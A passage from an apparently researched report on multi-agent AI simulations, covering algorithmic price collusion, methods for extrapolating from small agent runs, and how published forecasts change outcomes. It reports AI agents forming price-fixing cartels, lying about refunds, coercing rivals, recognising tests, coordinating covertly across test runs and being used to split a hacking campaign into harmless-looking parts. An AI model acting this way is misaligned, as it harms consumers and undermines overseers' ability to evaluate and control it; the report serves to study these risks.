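The effect of the number of sellers also varies between studies. Keppo and colleagues' agents barely colluded in groups of five, while Lee's Claude and Gemini agents colluded strongly in groups of four, and Anthropic's agents did so in groups of up to eight when they could talk to each other. The base model and whether agents can communicate may therefore matter as much as the number of sellers.

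### Petrol stations and online shops

The closest field test is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt shifts in how a station set prices, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if it changed in several of these ways at about the same time.

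This method can misclassify stations, and stations that adopt software may already differ from those that don't. To reduce the second problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters depends less on any one station's conditions.

Stations without nearby competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both adopted it but not if only one did. Lee cites this pattern as evidence from real markets, as do Keppo and colleagues. The increase in margins was 28 per cent in the 2020 working paper. Better forecasts of demand should also have helped stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

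The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. This delay is consistent with programs gradually learning to avoid price cuts, but it does not closely match the Q-learning simulations. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes about 3,650 changes in a year, less than half a per cent of the 850,000 rounds that the simulated programs needed. Real software may learn faster, start from historical data or have managers who adjust its settings, and any of these could also produce a slow rise.

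Software can raise prices even when no program learns to collude. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) examined hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers could change prices every hour and others only once a week, and the faster ones tended to charge less. A slow seller has less to gain from a low price because it knows that a fast rival will respond before the slow seller can change its price again.

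In the two-seller example, if the slow seller must choose first and the fast one then picks its most profitable response, the slow seller does best at about 1.64 and the fast one at about 1.54. Both prices exceed 1.47, although neither seller punishes the other or gives up any profit. A researcher who saw only the prices could easily mistake this for tacit collusion. Simulations in which all sellers move at once can miss this cause of high prices.

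### One pricing service for many landlords

Rents raise a different problem because many landlords buy recommendations from the same company. In the experiments, separate programs had to discover high prices by watching each other. A shared service that set both prices in the example to maximise joint profit would choose 1.92 in the first round, with no learning period or punishment. Even if it advised each client separately, it could use one landlord's private data to set another's rents.

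Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared American apartment buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not. Users raised rents more when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, which is consistent with the software improving their pricing. But a model in which users coordinated also fit the data better than one in which they set prices independently, and the researchers estimated that coordination added about 25 dollars a month to the rent per apartment. That estimate depends on how well their model predicts rents under competition, which nobody can observe directly.

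The main legal dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software. From late 2022, renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. The official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group), lists a fund of 359.9 million dollars for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing. The court did not decide who was right.

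Public authorities have brought separate cases. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage that would restrict the company's use of landlords' private data. In July 2026, the property manager Willow Bridge became the latest landlord to settle in a federal case in North Carolina, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. The District of Columbia reached deals worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

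Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the Justice Department's focus on shared information. The support is indirect, because they gave less data to one of two independent sellers, while a restriction on a shared service would affect all its clients. The allegations in the RealPage cases concern a service that connected its clients, so the settlements are not evidence that independent algorithms learn to collude. A simulation that gives every seller its own program would leave out the connection between clients.

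### Which predictions the field can test

Field evidence supports the prediction that pricing software can raise prices when competing sellers all use it. The German results fit this prediction best. The small size of the simulations is not a serious weakness here, because a town with two petrol stations has two sellers, and researchers do not have to extrapolate from a few agents to millions. The delay of about a year is also consistent with the general prediction that high prices can take time to develop, but it does not support any particular learning method.

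The field studies cannot show whether the programs punish price cuts. Stations and retailers do cut prices, but outsiders rarely know whether the reason was a local event, a change in costs or a manager's decision. Calvano and colleagues could rule out such reasons because they forced the cut themselves and kept everything else the same.

Public prices also do not show whether two stations use different programs, copies of one program, or a service with access to both stations' plans. Firms keep these details secret, so the German data cannot show whether mixing vendors protects customers.

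Results for language-model sellers have hardly been tested in real markets. Keppo and colleagues note that these deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The German study covers older software, so its agreement with the Q-learning experiments provides little evidence about whether GPT or Claude agents would behave in a real shop as they do in a 300-round game. Real customers may also complain or wait for a sale, which the simulated customers cannot do.

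Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a close replica of its market. Investigators could then try forced price cuts on the software that firms use. They would also need the rivals' programs in their trained state, because programs that had trained together lost most of their extra profit as soon as they were paired with new ones.

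## Methods for extrapolating from small runs

Researchers can simulate two competing petrol stations at full size, but they cannot afford a million agents that call a language model for every decision. To study larger populations, they can pay for more calls, use one model's answers for many similar agents, or replace the agents with surrogates, which are cheap statistical models fitted to the agents' recorded choices.

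### Running more agents

OASIS shows how quickly run time rises with the number of live agents. In one experiment on four high-end graphics processors, a time step took 20 seconds with 100 agents, 50 seconds with 1,000 and 15 minutes with 10,000. Even if time beyond that grew only in proportion to the number of agents, a million would need about 25 hours per step. OASIS reached a million by adding processors and activating few agents at a time, and it used a small base model, Llama 3 8B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a trade-off between computing power, run time, number of agents and how accurately each agent behaves.

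Yang and colleagues simulated 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users, and compared the results with the real data. The simulated curves were off by about 30 per cent on average, and the chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. They made no such comparison for the million-agent run. In a separate test with Reddit comments, agents tended to follow an initial dislike, whereas people tended to correct it.

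*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents with jobs, needs and friends in a virtual city. The agents had 5 million interactions, about one day's worth at the reported rate of 500 per agent per day. Without a language model, a step with a million simulated residents took only 0.17 seconds. Model calls took up most of the time, and the researchers ran their speed tests between five and seven in the morning, when the DeepSeek service they used was less busy.

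Piao and colleagues report that their agents reproduced findings from five areas of social research, including the effects of a basic income and of a hurricane. Such a match does not show that the simulation has the causes right, a point also made in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026). Both simulators were checked against people, so even a perfect match would not show that they predict what deployed AI agents do.

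### One answer for many agents

In *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic with about 400 model queries for each weekly decision. They sorted residents into archetypes by traits such as age, gender and income. They then asked GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each archetype would go to work, and used the share of "yes" answers as that archetype's probability of going to work. Each simulated resident's decision was drawn at random with that probability, so two people of the same archetype could act differently.

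When the prompt included case numbers and stimulus payments, the simulated changes in the workforce correlated positively with official data in three of the city's five boroughs. The researchers also compared archetypes with two alternatives, allowing at most 300 model queries per step. They fitted each simulation to past data and then used it to forecast infections and unemployment.

| Approach | Simulated people | Squared error, unemployment | Squared error, infections |
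|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 25 | 95 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 8.4 million | 41 | 2,915 |
| One model query per person | 300, scaled up | 57 | 4,312 |

The 300 individual agents did worst, even though they were more sophisticated than the fixed rules. This is a reason to be cautious about simply multiplying up the results of a small run. But a sample of 300 also leaves out most of the contacts through which a disease spreads, which may explain part of the error.

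Archetypes suit AI agents better than people in one respect. Two copies of a model with the same input are equally likely to take any given action, which is not true of two New Yorkers of the same age and income. But deployed agents rarely have the same input for long. After a few weeks, each has its own memory, and an archetype that ignores memory cannot represent an agent that has learned to distrust a particular supplier. Adding memory to the definition of a type multiplies the number of types until there are almost as many types as agents.

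### Recording choices and replaying them

Surrogates remove the language model from the simulation altogether. The method has five steps:

1. List the situations that an agent can face.
2. Give the model each situation and record its choices or their probabilities.
3. Store the results in a table, or fit a formula to them.
4. Simulate a population of any size, in which each agent draws its choices from the table or formula.
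5. Compare small simulated groups with live groups of the same size.

Flint and colleagues used a table for the naming game. With two words, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The table lists the probability of each word for each memory.

The researchers checked the table in two ways. For 64 memories of three interactions, they compared the stored probability with 1,000 live answers from Phi-4. Four of the 64 differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. They also ran live groups of different sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, and the share of runs ending on each word closely matched the simulations. The second check matters more for extrapolation because small errors in individual choices could add up once agents respond to each other.

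A complete table is possible only in a very simple game. With ten words instead of two, each interaction would have 100 possible outcomes, and five interactions would produce about 10 billion possible memories.

Itkin fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters. One example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Recording 3,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model cost 44 cents. More data helped only up to a point, and with fewer than four inputs in the formula, the error stayed too high no matter how many decisions Itkin recorded.

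Before fitting a surrogate, Itkin checks whether the result it should reproduce depends on the agents' behaviour at all. In EconAgent's published results, unemployment and economic output have a correlation of −0.918. The correlation is −0.998 when households decide whether to work by tossing a coin, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. We would therefore learn nothing about language models from a surrogate that reproduced this correlation.

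The link between unemployment and inflation depends on both behaviour and population size. In one version, the surrogate's correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. With 100 households, it ranged from −0.73 to +0.04, depending on the wording of the inflation figure in the prompt and whether the prompt included an instruction to reason.

Neural networks can serve as surrogates too, but they need far more data. *APS* (2026) describes one trained on 8 million model calls from a complete run of a million agents, then used to simulate 10 million agents. A new base model, prompt format or population would generally require collecting new data and retraining.

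### When an average is good enough

The simplest surrogate is a mean-field model, which treats the whole population as one average agent. Itkin's central result concerns the gap between the model's prediction and the behavior of a population of separate agents. That gap depends on what the agents react to.

| What each agent reacts to | Error as the number of agents *N* grows |
|---|---|
| The same population-wide average | Shrinks as 1/√*N* |
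| Its own imprecise reading of that average | Shrinks as 1/√*N*, then may level off |
| A signal shared within its community | Levels off |
| Its own contacts | Depends on the network, and can grow |

If all agents see the same average, they deviate from the model only because their individual choices are random, and that randomness averages out in a large group. If each agent works with a probability of 90 per cent, the share that works will typically differ from 90 per cent by 3 percentage points among 100 agents and by 0.3 points among 10,000.

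Misreadings do not always cancel out. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of working when it reads the signal correctly, 95 per cent when it reads it as too high and 50 per cent when it reads it as too low. If half the agents read too high and half too low, 72.5 per cent will work. The average reading is correct, so the model predicts 90 per cent, and adding agents does not reduce the error.

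The error stops shrinking at about

*N*\* = *v*/*m*²

where *m* is the average change that misreading causes in an agent's response and *v* is the variance of that change. For the DeepSeek households, Itkin calculated an *N*\* of about 29 for the decision to work and about 25,000 for the decision how much to spend. The response to the signal was strongly curved for work, as in the example above, and nearly straight for spending. In simulations of 100 to 3,200 agents, the error for work was already flat, while the error for spending kept shrinking.

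Both numbers are rough. When Itkin read the turning point off the simulated errors instead of using the formula, the same recorded decisions gave about 140 agents rather than 29. The lower number means that beyond a few dozen agents, the average-agent model of work gets no more accurate unless it accounts for the misreadings. It does not mean that 29 live agents can represent a million.

Communities cause a larger problem because their members share the same misleading signal. A million agents divided into 25 communities have only 25 independent signals, so the error shrinks with the square root of the number of communities, not the number of agents. In a surrogate version of OASIS, Itkin found that the error practically vanished in large populations when everyone shared one ranking of posts, but not when each interest group had a separate feed.

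When agents react to their own contacts, the surrogate also needs the right network. In Smallville, news of a party reached 13 of the 25 characters. In Itkin's surrogate, it reached about 7 if each character had four contacts, about 19 if each had ten, and all 25 if everyone could talk to everyone. In a surrogate version of AgentSociety, the error stayed level as the population grew if the number of contacts per agent was fixed, but increased if agents in larger populations had more contacts.

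Modelling each community separately usually solves the community problem. Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of recorded decisions from five developers' models, and the main predictions held for 12 of them. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which separate modelling helped less than predicted. The large populations in these tests consisted of fitted agents, not live ones, so the tests are good evidence about averaging but cannot show that the fitted choices remain accurate when thousands of language-model agents interact.

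Many deployed agents deal mainly with a few colleagues, customers and services, so a single average agent would probably represent them badly. Researchers can instead simulate each surrogate separately, as Flint and colleagues did. This takes more computing than simulating one average agent, but far less than running live models.

### How errors build up over time

A surrogate that is almost right at each step can still be badly wrong after a hundred. Let *e* be the largest error it adds in one step and *L* the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. After *T* steps, Itkin's upper limit on the total error is

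*e*(*L*^*T* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

If *L* is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds *e*/(1 − *L*). If *L* is exactly 1, the limit on the total is *Te*, which grows steadily. If *L* is above 1, the limit grows exponentially.

If each step adds an error of 1 percentage point, the total stays below 10 points with *L* = 0.9, however long the simulation runs. With *L* = 1, it could reach 100 points after 100 steps. With *L* = 1.05, the upper limit on the total passes 100 points after 37 steps, so it no longer rules out any error in a percentage.

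A majority that grows by attracting followers has an *L* above 1. In the simple rule for agents that follow a visible majority, *L* equals the majority force *b*, so when *b* is 2, a small error in a nearly even split can double each round. A surrogate may therefore correctly predict that one side will win but not reliably predict which side or when. Many system-level failures involve this kind of amplification, and long surrogate runs are least reliable for these failures.

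### What a fixed surrogate leaves out

A surrogate with a fixed set of choices cannot learn or invent anything. It can take past events into account if researchers include them among its inputs, and Itkin found that earlier interactions did affect how DeepSeek agents changed their attitudes. But it can respond to those events only in ways found in the recorded choices. If researchers had fitted surrogates to OpenAI's agents before July 2026 and given them a choice of ordinary work steps, no simulated agent would have started a message board, even in a population of a billion.

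A small run can also miss a failure because it leaves out part of the agents' surroundings. TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with language-model investors, produced occasional extreme price changes, as real markets do. Itkin's surrogate investors also followed trends and copied their peers, but in a simple market their trades produced almost no extreme changes. These appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly each trade moved the price, a value he could not have learned by questioning the investors.

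### When formatting changes the result

Prompts affect the results of both surrogates and live simulations. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent had the same personality, a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff. When the researchers described this personality in a bullet list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had much less effect.

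Formatting can also affect what a larger group does. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle, where each could move forward, move back or stay. GPT agents gathered in one place in every run when they read a short numerical summary of the others' positions, but never when they read a histogram of how many agents were in each part of the circle. Claude agents did the opposite when each move was large. The summary leaves out some detail, so formatting may not explain the whole difference.

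Ezaki and colleagues then measured how single agents responded to fixed positions, but these measurements did not fully explain why some groups gathered and others did not. This is a good reason to compare a surrogate with live groups, even when the surrogate reproduces individual choices well.

Ye and colleagues propose an audit called TRAILS to find such effects. It lists eight features of a simulation's design, such as the base model, memory and population size, and five features of how the prompt presents it, such as format and wording. The audit has five steps:

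1. State the claim that the simulation should support.
2. Choose which features to change, and decide whether each is part of the claim or only a technical detail.
3. Record in advance what result would count as preserving the claim.
4. Make the changes and report how the result responds.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions in which it held.

The verdict is "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". A claim about GPT-5.2 agents cooperating would be implementation-sensitive, because it depends on bullet points.

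The audit is for simulations of people, where prompt format is only a technical detail. In simulations of AI agents, format is part of what is being studied, since deployed agents do have prompts in different formats. A 76-point gap would then be a finding about the agents, and predicting how a deployed population will behave would require knowing how common each format is. Ye and colleagues also list population size, but neither of their two case studies tested whether changing it alters the result.

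### A worked protocol

Researchers can test an extrapolation from a small run to a deployed population one stage at a time, though no single method covers every stage. Suppose a team wants to know how much work agents lose by overwriting each other's files. The figures below are invented.

The team first checks that agents acting at random do not produce the same losses. It then runs groups of 25, 50 and 100 agents for 24 hours, keeping the number of contacts per agent the same. The average losses are 4.0, 5.7 and 8.0 per cent. In the groups of 100, the loss rises from 3.6 per cent after 6 hours to 5.8 after 12 and 8.0 after 24.

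The next step is to find at least two growth laws that fit each set of results. Losses could grow with the square root of the number of agents, or they could level off at 12 per cent. Over time, they could rise by 2.2 points each time the duration doubles, or level off with a time constant of 12 hours. All four fit the existing data well, but their predictions soon diverge beyond it.

| Growth law | Next size or duration | One more doubling | Far beyond the tests |
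|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number of agents | 200 agents: 11.3% | 400 agents: 16.0% | 10,000 agents: 80% |
| Levels off as agents are added | 200 agents: 9.6% | 400 agents: 10.7% | 10,000 agents: 11.9% |
| 2.2 points per doubling of time | 48 hours: 10.2% | 96 hours: 12.4% | Six months: 25% |
| Levels off over time | 48 hours: 9.1% | 96 hours: 9.2% | Six months: 9.3% |

The team writes down these predictions, with margins of error, before running the next test. It should also deposit them somewhere that records the date. Itkin registered predictions but saved them with the results in the project's own archive, so the archive does not prove which came first.

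The team then runs the larger groups and rejects any law whose prediction is wrong. If losses typically vary by 3 percentage points between runs, the average of 20 runs with 200 agents is accurate to about 0.7 points, which is barely enough to distinguish a prediction of 9.6 per cent from one of 11.3 per cent. Ten runs with 400 agents use the same number of agent-hours and easily distinguish 10.7 from 16.0 per cent. Under population pacing, the team would take the smaller step if growth itself could be dangerous, but the larger step is more informative when losses are harmless.

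The team can also make a prediction with a surrogate fitted to choices from the groups of 100. It uses the surrogate to simulate 400 agents and compares the result with the live runs. If the surrogate matched the live runs at 100 agents but not at 400, the live agents may be doing something that the recorded choices did not include, and the team can look for it in the logs of the 400-agent runs.

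The team then repeats the tests with a different prompt format, a mixture of base models and a network with hubs. It should also run at least one test that increases size and duration together, such as 400 agents for 96 hours, because large groups may need longer to reach the same state. To study failures too rare to appear in these runs, the team needs sampling methods designed for rare events.

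After two successful doublings, the team would still be far from deployment scale, since going from 400 agents to a million takes about eleven more. If both laws for group size pass every test the team can run, it should report that losses among 10,000 agents could be from 12 to 80 per cent, rather than pick the curve that fits slightly better.

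## How published simulations change what they predict

A forecast can be sound when researchers make it and still turn out wrong because people act on it. If the team in the last example publishes its forecast of lost work, developers may change how agents share files, and the losses may never occur. Larger or longer simulations cannot remove this source of error, which is called reflexivity.

### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

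A prediction is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it describes, and self-fulfilling if it leads them to bring it about. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated the self-fulfilling kind with a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Warnings about AI agents could have either effect. Companies that read about agents sabotaging each other on shared servers may give each agent its own server, but attackers who read about a successful attack may learn how to repeat it.

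The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. People adapt their behaviour to the policies in force, so a government that changes a policy cannot count on patterns in past data to continue. The same applies to surrogates. A surrogate fitted to the choices of sellers that share price data may predict those sellers well. But if a regulator bans the sharing, the sellers' owners will probably write new instructions, and the recorded choices will no longer show how the sellers behave.

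### When repeated forecasts settle

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts this problem into mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, it charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best possible prediction for the outcomes it produces.

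One way to look for a stable forecast is to publish a forecast, observe the outcome, fit a new forecast to that outcome and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a stable forecast under three conditions:

- The measure of error is smooth, so it has no sudden jumps or corners.
- It is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has one clear minimum.
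- A small change in the forecast does not have an outsized effect on the outcome.

If any of these conditions fails, the forecasts may never settle. Squared error meets the first two. When it is used to score a forecast of a single failure rate, the third condition requires that raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the actual rate by less than one point.

Suppose that 20 per cent of deployments would fail without a warning, and that a published forecast *f* of up to 0.2 lowers the failure rate to

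0.2(1 − 5*f*) = 0.2 − *f*

A forecast of 0.2 accurately describes what would happen if it were not published, but publishing it lowers the rate to zero and makes it look badly wrong. A forecast of 0.1 lowers the rate to 0.1 and proves correct.

Repeated forecasting does not reach that value here, because raising the forecast by one point lowers the rate by exactly one point. A researcher who first forecasts 0.2 observes no failures, so the next forecast is 0. Nobody takes precautions, the rate returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. If people responded half as strongly, the rate would be 0.2 − 0.5*f*, and the forecasts would be 0.2, 0.1, 0.15, 0.125 and so on, settling at about 0.133.

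*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that forecasts settle in a broader class of cases if each one is fitted to data from several earlier rounds rather than only the latest one. In the example, averaging the first two observed rates, 0 and 0.2, gives a third forecast of 0.1, which is correct.

A forecast that looks wrong can be more useful than a correct one. Publishing a forecast of 0.2 prevents every failure, whereas after a forecast of 0.1, one deployment in ten still fails, as predicted. The 0.2 forecast also has the smaller average squared error if we score each deployment separately, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Its error is 0.04, because every outcome is 0 and the forecast is always off by 0.2. The error for the 0.1 forecast is 0.09, mostly because of the deployments that fail. But a researcher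 whose reputation depends on matching the overall failure rate would have a reason to publish 0.1, the weaker warning.

The theory is hard to apply directly to AI agents because it assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response. Readers who remember a false alarm may ignore the next one, and developers may have replaced the base model by then.

### Did the vending cartels disappear?

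The best-documented response by a developer involves two later versions of Vending-Bench from the company Andon Labs. In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can message each other. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena.

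Anderson writes that such behaviours "disappeared" after Anthropic left certain training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's account in the Opus 4.8 system card is narrower. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The passage is about Vending-Bench 2, where the agent has no rival sellers, and does not mention cartels. Anthropic reports there that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier concerning behaviour.

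The cartels became less frequent but did not disappear. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the new model no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. It still fixed prices, in one case agreeing to a rival's proposal and raising the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, describes a partial return to the earlier behaviour.

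| Model | Price fixing | Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Formed cartels | About $8,000 |
| Opus 4.7 | Formed cartels | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | Less often; 4 of 12 runs in Andon Labs' internal simulations | $2,992 |
| Fable 5 | 9 of 12 runs in the same internal simulations | Lower than Opus 4.7 |

With only 12 runs per model, a difference as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would occur by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price fixing, which Opus 4.8 accepted but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 may differ from Opus 4.8 partly because it sent about six times as many messages to other agents, although a larger share of its messages also concerned coordination.

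This is reasonable evidence that misbehaviour led Anthropic to change its training, but weaker evidence that a published simulation did. Anthropic does not say which result prompted the decision, or give figures for how much the training had contributed to the misbehaviour. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways that could have affected its behaviour.

Profits fell after the change, and Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. It did better with less reasoning, ending with $5,787, so the removed training probably does not explain the whole drop. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that removing the training also weakened the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A simulation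 of the old model would have revealed the risk of cartels but not the new model's greater vulnerability to fraud.

Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the misbehaviour. If that training brings back some of the old misbehaviour, the original warning could become relevant again. Readers may find it hard to track whether this happens, because Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, has no section on Vending-Bench.

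### Rules and users

There is less evidence that simulations have changed rules. The Australian government's industry department funded the August 2026 report on multi-agent risks by Reid and colleagues, which identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody can. But the report makes no policy recommendations and, according to a notice at the front, does not commit the government to any course of action, so its publication is not itself a regulatory response. Only four months have passed since then, which is a short time for a government to draft a new rule.

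The clearer changes in rules followed events in real use, not simulations. For example, the proposed settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of landlords' data came from a dispute over actual rents. Regulators may wait until a failure has harmed someone, so it is hard to say how strongly they respond to simulations.

Evidence about users is weaker still. No survey or usage data cited here shows whether people changed how they deploy or trust agents after reading about a simulation. Anthropic's figures show how often people interrupt its coding agent, but not why. After a later vending test, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* advised companies to require human review of price changes, refund denials and claims to suppliers above set levels of value or risk. If many companies followed this advice, real agents would have fewer chances to fix prices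 than simulated ones, but the article does not show that any did.

A developer could measure the effect by showing a warning to a random half of its business customers, then comparing how many in each half add an approval step.

### Reports that become training data

A published simulation can also affect later models directly, because developers train them on text from the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details of a fictional scenario from the company's research on deceptive models. Transcripts from those experiments had entered its training data. The experiments involved single models, so the case shows that published research can affect later models this way, but not that it spreads failures of group behaviour.

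Anderson expects accounts of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face to appear in future training data too. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but warns that accounts of repeated incidents could act as a self-fulfilling prediction, making each new generation of models more likely to form unauthorised groups. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without the accounts.

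### Models that recognise a test

Training on published tests could also help a model recognise a test, although models can pick up other clues, such as unnaturally tidy messages. Anthropic tracks how often its models mention that they may be in a test. The rate peaked with two models from late 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, then fell, and rose again in 2026. Anthropic reports similar rates for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

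Anthropic reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models were asked to distinguish real records of use from synthetic versions of the same tasks. Opus 4.8 was 79 per cent accurate and Opus 4.7 was 68 per cent accurate. In 26.3 per cent of runs in one sabotage evaluation, Opus 4.8 raised the possibility, without being asked, that it was being tested. It did so in only 1.2 per cent of runs in another evaluation, where the testers had already written the start of a sabotage attempt into the record.

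Recognizing a test may matter more in a group, because one agent can tell the others. If each of ten agents had an independent 26.3 per cent chance of mentioning a test, at least one would do so in about 95 per cent of runs. The figure would probably be lower for copies of one model, since they tend to notice or miss the same clues. Even so, a rate that seems tolerable for one agent could affect most runs when the agents share a chat.

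It is hard to predict which way agents' reasoning about being in a simulation would bias the results. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 once declined to fix prices because doing so was risky and probably against the rules, and that it sometimes reasoned about punishments that might be built into the simulation. Andon Labs also reports that Fable 5 considered withholding a payment because the customers were simulated. Reasoning like Opus 4.8's could make agents look safer than they would be in a real market, while reasoning like Fable 5's could make them look more dangerous.

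When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Opus 4.8, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. That is somewhat reassuring, but the effects could be larger in long simulations with many agents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique, argues that the card's reassurances go further than its evidence for several reasons, including test awareness, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

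More realistic settings may make simulations harder for models to recognise. Opus 4.8 easily recognised fully simulated sessions, but had more trouble recognising tests that continued real coding sessions in a sealed-off copy of the software. Researchers could start a multi-agent simulation from real message histories in the same way, if the people in those histories agreed or the researchers could remove private data.

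### Judging a warning whose failure never came

If a predicted failure does not occur, the prediction may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it and prevented the failure. Comparison groups can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose researchers predict failures in 20 per cent of deployments and a developer has a fix. The developer could install it for a random half of its customers in January and for the rest in March. If 2 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second have failures in February, the prediction was accurate and the fix works. If the rate is 2 per cent in both groups, the prediction was too high or customers took their own precautions.

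Staggering a fix is easier to justify than withholding it from some customers altogether, and developers often release updates gradually anyway. But even a two-month delay may be unacceptable if the failure could cause serious harm.

Comparing agents with and without a fix is harder when they interact, because fixing some agents can protect others. Suppose the failure rate in February is 4 per cent among agents with the fix and 12 per cent among those without it, but would have been 20 per cent if no agents had the fix. The forecast of 20 per cent would look too high, and the fix would seem to lower the failure rate by 8 percentage points instead of 16. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning the fix to whole companies or platforms whose agents rarely interact with agents elsewhere.

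Researchers can also make a forecast conditional on nobody responding to it. For example, they might predict that 20 per cent of deployments will fail within six months if developers keep the current training and users keep their current approval settings. If developers then change the training and the failures don't occur, that does not refute the forecast. The conditions must be specific enough for others to check, or researchers could explain away any failed forecast by saying that somebody must have responded.

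If Opus 4.7 still forms cartels in the same version of the Arena in which Opus 4.8 rarely does, the decline in cartels comes from the change of model and not from a change in the test. This comparison doesn't show whether either model would fix prices for real shops.

### Do most warnings change anything?

Reflexivity may be a minor problem if most warnings have little effect. Anderson gives several examples of predicted failures that happened anyway, including the July 2026 incident. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had warned that attackers could split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had done this with Claude agents in a spying campaign. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

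When people respond only weakly to a forecast, researchers can mostly ignore the effect of publishing it. If a forecast of *f* lowered the failure rate in the earlier example only to 0.2(1 − 0.5*f*), a forecast of 0.2 would be followed by a rate of 0.18. That difference is much smaller than most other errors in extrapolating from a small run.

However, a list of incidents is a biased sample of warnings, because a warning that prevents a failure leaves no incident. The warnings in these examples were also too broad for any particular company to know what to fix. The vending results described the behaviour of a named model, so its developer could change its training. Such specific warnings are probably more likely to change what they predict, so researchers have more reason to attach conditions to a forecast about one company's agents than to a general warning about the ecosystem.
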